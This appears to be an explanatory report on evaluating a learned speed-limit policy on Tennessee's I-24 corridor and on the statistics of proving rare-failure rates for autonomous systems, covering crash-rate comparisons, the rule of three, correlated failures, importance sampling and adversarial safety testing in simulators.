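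The first row shows how misleading a test can be when it relies on the same sensors as the system. If the radar misses a brief slowdown, the policy gives no warning and the evaluation doesn't count it as missed. Better input data also removed about half of the policy's missed warnings, so many of them came from the sensors and the averaging of their data, not from the network. But the measure is strict, since it counts a driver who passed a sign showing 40 before slowing to 28 as unwarned.

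The policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion. The researchers identified 546 such events in radar data from January 1 to June 20, 2024. The learned policy responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules, a reduction of 75%. Before March 8, the policy was still running in the background. When traffic center staff also recorded an event, they entered it more than nine minutes after it began. Some staff now treat an unexpected change on the signs as a hint to check nearby cameras.

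### Where the 26% comes from

Zhang and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2025 paper that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live on June 20, 2023, with the year after. They counted crashes that caused visible congestion and grouped them by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning that it showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

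| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a month, sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Crashes a month, sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both groups | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The abstract's 26% appears to be the gap between the 14% fall and the 12% rise. If so, it depends on the assumption that crashes near active signs would otherwise have risen at the same rate as those near inactive ones. This is possible, since traffic grew by 6.6%, but crashes in congestion and on a clear road have different causes and may not follow the same trend.

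The total number of crashes barely changed, though it fell by about 5.5% when adjusted for traffic. The method of classifying crashes could also explain the pattern, because the researchers used reconstructed sign activity for the first year and actual logs for the second. If the two methods classified about three crashes a month differently, crashes would seem to fall in one group and rise in the other, even if the signs had no effect. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found the older radar data too limited to fully describe traffic before the signs.

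The 14% fall, from about 221 crashes a year to 190, could also be due to chance. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The paper calls these results preliminary.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a summary posted in July, credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes. It repeats the earlier monthly figures, 18.4 and 15.8, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. The 14% applies only to crashes near active signs, though the summary's headline describes it as a fall in crashes on the corridor.

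The summary draws on the state transport department's report, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), which also mentions the 12% rise near inactive signs. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Daniel Work, a member of the Vanderbilt team, checked one of the drafts. In the report's broader comparison, which covers far more crashes, primary crashes fell 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year. The baseline began in January 2021, when the pandemic still affected traffic.

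### The separate Tennessee evaluation

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, did more to account for other influences. They used three other highway sections around Nashville to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had over two years without the signs, then compared this estimate with the actual number.

| Type of crash | Two years before | Two years after | Estimate without signs | Difference from estimate |
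|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,341 | 1,130 | 1,314 | −14.0% |
| Sideswipe | 674 | 552 | 571 | −3.2% |
| Minor injury | 487 | 405 | 452 | −10.4% |
| Possible injury | 290 | 215 | 261 | −17.5% |
| Property damage only | 1,935 | 1,669 | 1,734 | −3.8% |

Rear-end crashes are the type the signs should prevent, so it is encouraging that they fell much more than sideswipes. Across all levels of severity, crashes fell by about 15% from the first two years to the last two, but they were only about 6% below the estimate. If the model is right, most of the fall would have happened anyway, and comparing the two periods without a comparison group would overstate the signs' effect.

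The 14% fall in rear-end crashes matches the earlier 14% only by coincidence. The rear-end figure covers a different type of crash and a longer period, and it is relative to an estimate.

Gu and Han also report an 18.1% reduction in suspected serious injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes after the signs went live and an estimate of 29 without them, which would be an increase. The 18.1% is correct only if the actual number was 24, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) reports 18.1% as the reduction in all crashes, about three times what the evaluation's figures imply.

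The two research teams also disagree about secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion caused by an earlier crash. Zhang and colleagues found a 50% fall, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Gu and Han counted 213 in the two years before the signs and 174 in the two years after, a fall of 18%. Both teams found a decrease, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Not all the counts show fewer crashes. Another table in Gu and Han's report lists 2,970 crashes before and 3,046 after. The tables may cover different stretches of road or use different data, and Gu and Han warn that nobody has fully reconciled Tennessee's crash databases.

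The signs did not clearly save time. Gu and Han found that the average westbound trip at peak hours rose from 27.9 to 31.9 minutes, although traffic was growing and trips had been getting longer before the signs were installed. They therefore left time savings out of their cost-benefit analysis and estimated a return of $1.13 for every dollar spent on the wider road project. Castro and Barbour found almost no change in travel times but included reduced delay costs, assumed a longer lifespan and a lower discount rate, and estimated a return of $4.98.

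### Learning or speed limits?

None of these crash figures isolates the effect of the learned policy, because every "after" period includes months when the old rules controlled the signs:

| Evaluation | "After" period | Share under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | June 2023 to June 2024 | 28% |
| Castro and Barbour | June 2023 to December 2024 | 53% |
| Gu and Han | July 2023 to June 2025 | 66% |

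The fixed rules therefore set the speed limits for most of the year covered by the 14% and 26% figures. Zhang and colleagues say they combined the two systems to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. Castro and Barbour compare the AI system with no decision system, not with the fixed rules. Gu and Han aimed to evaluate the signs themselves and write that the AI system "was not evaluated."

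The road also changed in other ways. The same overhead structures carry signs that tell drivers when a lane is closed, and the wider project extended ramps and added emergency pull-offs. Comparisons with other roads can account for regional changes, such as growing traffic, but they can't separate the effect of the speed limits from the effects of other improvements on I-24.

Variable speed limits can reduce crashes without trained agents. The 2024 deployment paper cites a Belgian study in which variable limits cut injury crashes by 18% and rear-end crashes by 20%. The decreases in crashes on I-24 are therefore about what one might expect from variable limits alone.

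A direct test would switch at random between the learned policy and the old rules, perhaps weekly, and compare crashes near active signs. With about 190 such crashes a year, the test would have to run for roughly 15 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. The warning tests can compare the two systems much sooner because queues form every working day, but it is still unknown how many crashes a better warning prevents.

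## What a test record can prove about rare failures

An experiment on I-24 would need about 15 years to detect a 10% difference in crashes between two ways of setting speed limits, and studying rarer failures takes much longer records. A short calculation shows how long, starting with the most favorable case, a system that hasn't failed at all.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

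If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

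After 1,000 games without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.3%, or one failure in 333 games. The agent may be much better than that, but the record can't show it. OpenAI Five won its first 458 games in Arena, which gives a bound of 0.66%. Over the whole event, it lost 0.58% of its games.

For a target of one death per 100 million miles, p is 0.00000001 per mile, so a car would have to drive 300 million miles without a death. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is roughly 4.7/n.

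Two harder questions take much longer to answer:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Failure rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

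For the second row, estimating a rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer car needs a longer test because it takes more miles to reach 96 deaths. The third row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement.

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive such distances before releasing a car to the public. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered 271 million miles. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the RAND figure applies to one unchanging system that causes no deaths, so the distance alone doesn't establish a fatality rate.

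Common failures are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would average about half a death over the same distance, so a car no safer than they are would have a 58% chance of covering it without a death. Fewer crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail in some rare situation at high speed.

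### Trials that depend on each other

Real failures often come in clusters. A car may drive well for months and then misjudge every bend in the first snowstorm. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with a second number, λ, the probability that one failure leads straight to another. If x is the overall failure rate, the chance of n trials without a failure becomes

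(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, a failure doesn't make another more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose a system fails in 1% of trials, more than three times the bound that 1,000 faultless trials seem to establish:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 1,000 trials without failure |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent trials) | 0.004% |
| 90% | 36% |
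| 99% | 89% |
| 100% | 99% |

In the third row, failures come in runs of 100 on average, so most samples of 1,000 trials contain no failures. In the last row, the system either always works or always fails, so trials after the first add no information.

An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao considered a target of one failure per 10,000 demands, which British assessors had used for a nuclear plant's safety system. Their hypothetical assessor sees a 5% chance that failures cluster, and they calculated the lowest confidence that the system meets the target consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean record would be unlikely even for a system that comfortably meets the target, but would be expected if the tests were too easy or the checking program missed failures. The calculation is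 deliberately pessimistic, and a real assessor could investigate those two possibilities.

Copies of the same policy cause a similar problem. If ten opponents each repeat one strategy 100 times, the 1,000 games are closer to ten trials, because a fixed policy tends to respond to the same play in the same way. Ten faultless trials give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Likewise, 1,000 cars running the same network on the same streets can build up a huge combined mileage without meeting a certain type of junction. If roadworks then create one, every car that arrives may make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would make different mistakes.

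### New software and new conditions

Test results apply to the software that produced them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a test car causes a death, the redesign that follows can make the earlier data obsolete. Routine updates raise the same problem. If a company drives 275 million miles without a death but divides them equally among ten versions, the latest version has only 27.5 million miles. That record gives an upper bound of 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

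This may be too strict, since most updates change little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup without machine learning, such as a system that brings the car to a safe stop, could keep overall reliability steady while the learned part changes. But engineers would have to show that the backup still handles any new mistakes the updated policy makes.

Evidence gathered before the road tests can also reduce the number of test miles needed. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, even with the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10%. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

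Simulator results can justify part of that starting confidence, and Zhao and colleagues name simulation as one possible source. But the sevenfold difference in mileage comes entirely from the assessor's judgment before the first mile, so a good simulator score helps only if the simulator includes the situations in which people die.

A test record may no longer apply when conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car completes 1,000 trips on dry roads without failure, and 5% of its later trips are in snow. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% on dry roads, but the tests put no limit on the rate in snow. If the car failed on every snowy trip, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.3% + 5% = 5.3%. Opponents and other road users are also part of the conditions. KataGo's record in normal games did not reveal its vulnerability to the cyclic attack,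 and Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km between incidents applies only to traffic made up of careful copies of its own policy.

### Searching for failures

A good system passes most tests, so waiting for failures to turn up is slow. Researchers can instead use adversarial search to look for them deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied this to a self-driving car in a highway simulator. One network controlled the eight cars nearest the test car, choosing a lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration for each car ten times a second. The network earned 20 points if the test car crashed and nothing otherwise.

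With standard PPO training, the network did not learn to cause more crashes, because so few moments in ordinary driving affect whether a crash follows. Training worked once the researchers discarded the steps with no immediate danger, which made up 99.3% of the total. Gigaflow's advantage filtering helped for much the same reason. In one crash the search found, a car cut in front of the test car, a second changed lanes beside it, and a third sped up from behind until the test car had no way out.

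As with the attacks on KataGo, such crashes don't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the test, then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with a weight of

W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

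Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, the test car crashes in 1% of those cases, and it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips. A tester can run 10,000 simulated trips at the natural frequency or make half of them include a cut-in:

| | Natural frequency | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected cut-ins | 1 | 5,000 |
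| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |

The estimate from importance sampling is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one crash per million trips. Seeing 50 crashes at the natural frequency would take 50 million trips.

The method works badly if the tester has guessed wrong about which situations are dangerous. In this example, trips without a cut-in have a weight of about 2, so a single crash on one of them would add 0.0002 to the estimate, 200 times the previous figure. If such crashes are possible but rare, most tests of this size will miss them and give an estimate that is much too low. A situation that the tester never includes can't contribute to the estimate at all.

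Feng and colleagues trained a network to choose q. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous move with a probability the network had learned. The weight for a drive is the product of the ratios for every move. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
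|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the tracks, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, shared the road with simulated traffic, so it could crash into simulated cars without hitting anything real. For the 400-meter drives, the researchers also ran 234 million simulations with natural traffic. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million of these drives, compared with once in 312 drives with trained traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate and mix of crash types, within the precision of the tests.

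Another version of the training procedure produced traffic that led to an underestimate of the crash rate. The researchers could recognize the error because they had results from natural traffic for comparison. A tester who uses the method to avoid running hundreds of millions of drives won't have those results.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match, on average, the results of ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. The traffic model comes from recordings of real driving. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimate in the cut-in example is ten times too low, and running more tests won't correct it. The simulations also mainly covered road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers that the paper lists for describing a driving situation. Weather belongs to one of the others. Importance sampling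 reduces the number of tests needed, but engineers still need real driving data to check the simulator. Near misses are useful for this because they happen much more often than crashes.

### The case for learning from games

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and recommended supplementing road tests with other methods, including simulation, though they warned that uncertainty would remain. In a game, as in a simulator, a policy can lose a million times without hurting anyone, so researchers can let people attack it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI took confidence from Arena for this reason. The attacks on KataGo support the argument better than Arena does. They exposed a serious fault that years of normal play had missed and then showed that three plausible repairs were inadequate, in an experiment that few operators of a real safety system would allow.

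Games also let researchers control the conditions. In his Atari experiments, Castro changed how many recent frames an agent receives, or how long it repeats each action, and found large effects on its score. On a road, the weather and traffic would change at the same time, so it would be hard to tell what caused a change in performance.

Another argument is that methods used in games also work in the real world. OpenAI reused its Dota 2 training system for a robotic hand, and MAPPO was used in StarCraft battles and later for highway signs. These are real successes, but Castro notes that most, if not all, real-world uses of reinforcement learning have needed a team of experts. A good real-world result is therefore partly evidence about the engineers and the safeguards they added, and a game score measures neither.

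### The case against

The first objection is that a game program contains all the game's rules, while nobody can write down everything that may happen on a street. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) list several ways real use departs from training in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The number of agents changes, their goals shift, they stop acting in step, and they meet unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues don't expect one method to handle everything. They want researchers to state which assumption a test changes, when it changes, how much the agents may adapt and what counts as success. Game results reported this way would be better evidence of reliability.

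Games have exact rewards too. A match ends in a win or a loss, whereas researchers had to reward the I-24 policy for orderly speed limits as a stand-in for safety. Even in games, researchers often simplify the reward to make training easier. Castro describes a common practice of limiting every Atari reward to between −1 and 1, so that an agent can't distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000. This is harmless if the aim is a good Atari player, but the same limit on penalties in a driving simulator could make a scratched bumper count as much as a death.

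A game resets after a loss, but a highway crash can cause secondary crashes. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GCMRBench* that tests with a fixed number of steps and a score to maximize only weakly reflect how well agents would do in real use. They offer 22 simulated tasks for pairs of robot arms, scored by whether the robots complete the task. Task completion is a more relevant measure for a factory, but the results still come from a simulator and can vary greatly between training runs. In one stacking task, a method averaged a 76% success rate over five runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tried policies on real robots but report no success rates for those trials.

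Finally, losing a game harms no one. This makes games convenient for research, but it also affects what agents learn. The racing drone Swift could fly close to its limit because a crash would only lose it the race. A designer can add a large penalty for crashing, as Gigaflow's engineers did, but has to choose its size, and the people harmed in a real accident may have had no say in that choice.

### Comparing scores with failures in use

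To settle the argument more directly, researchers could rank several systems by their scores in a game or simulator, rank them again by their failure rates in use, and see whether the rankings agree. This would take more than a few systems, because two unrelated rankings of three systems match exactly one time in six. With five systems, they match one time in 120. Each system would also need enough use under similar conditions for researchers to count its failures.

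The best-known projects can't supply these figures. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were used only in their games, and the published results for Xiaomi's cars, the X-62A and I-24 don't include a rate of serious failures for the learned policy alone. DeepMind's football robots have scores from both the simulator and hardware, but all the scores come from one policy, and missed shots are not rare failures.
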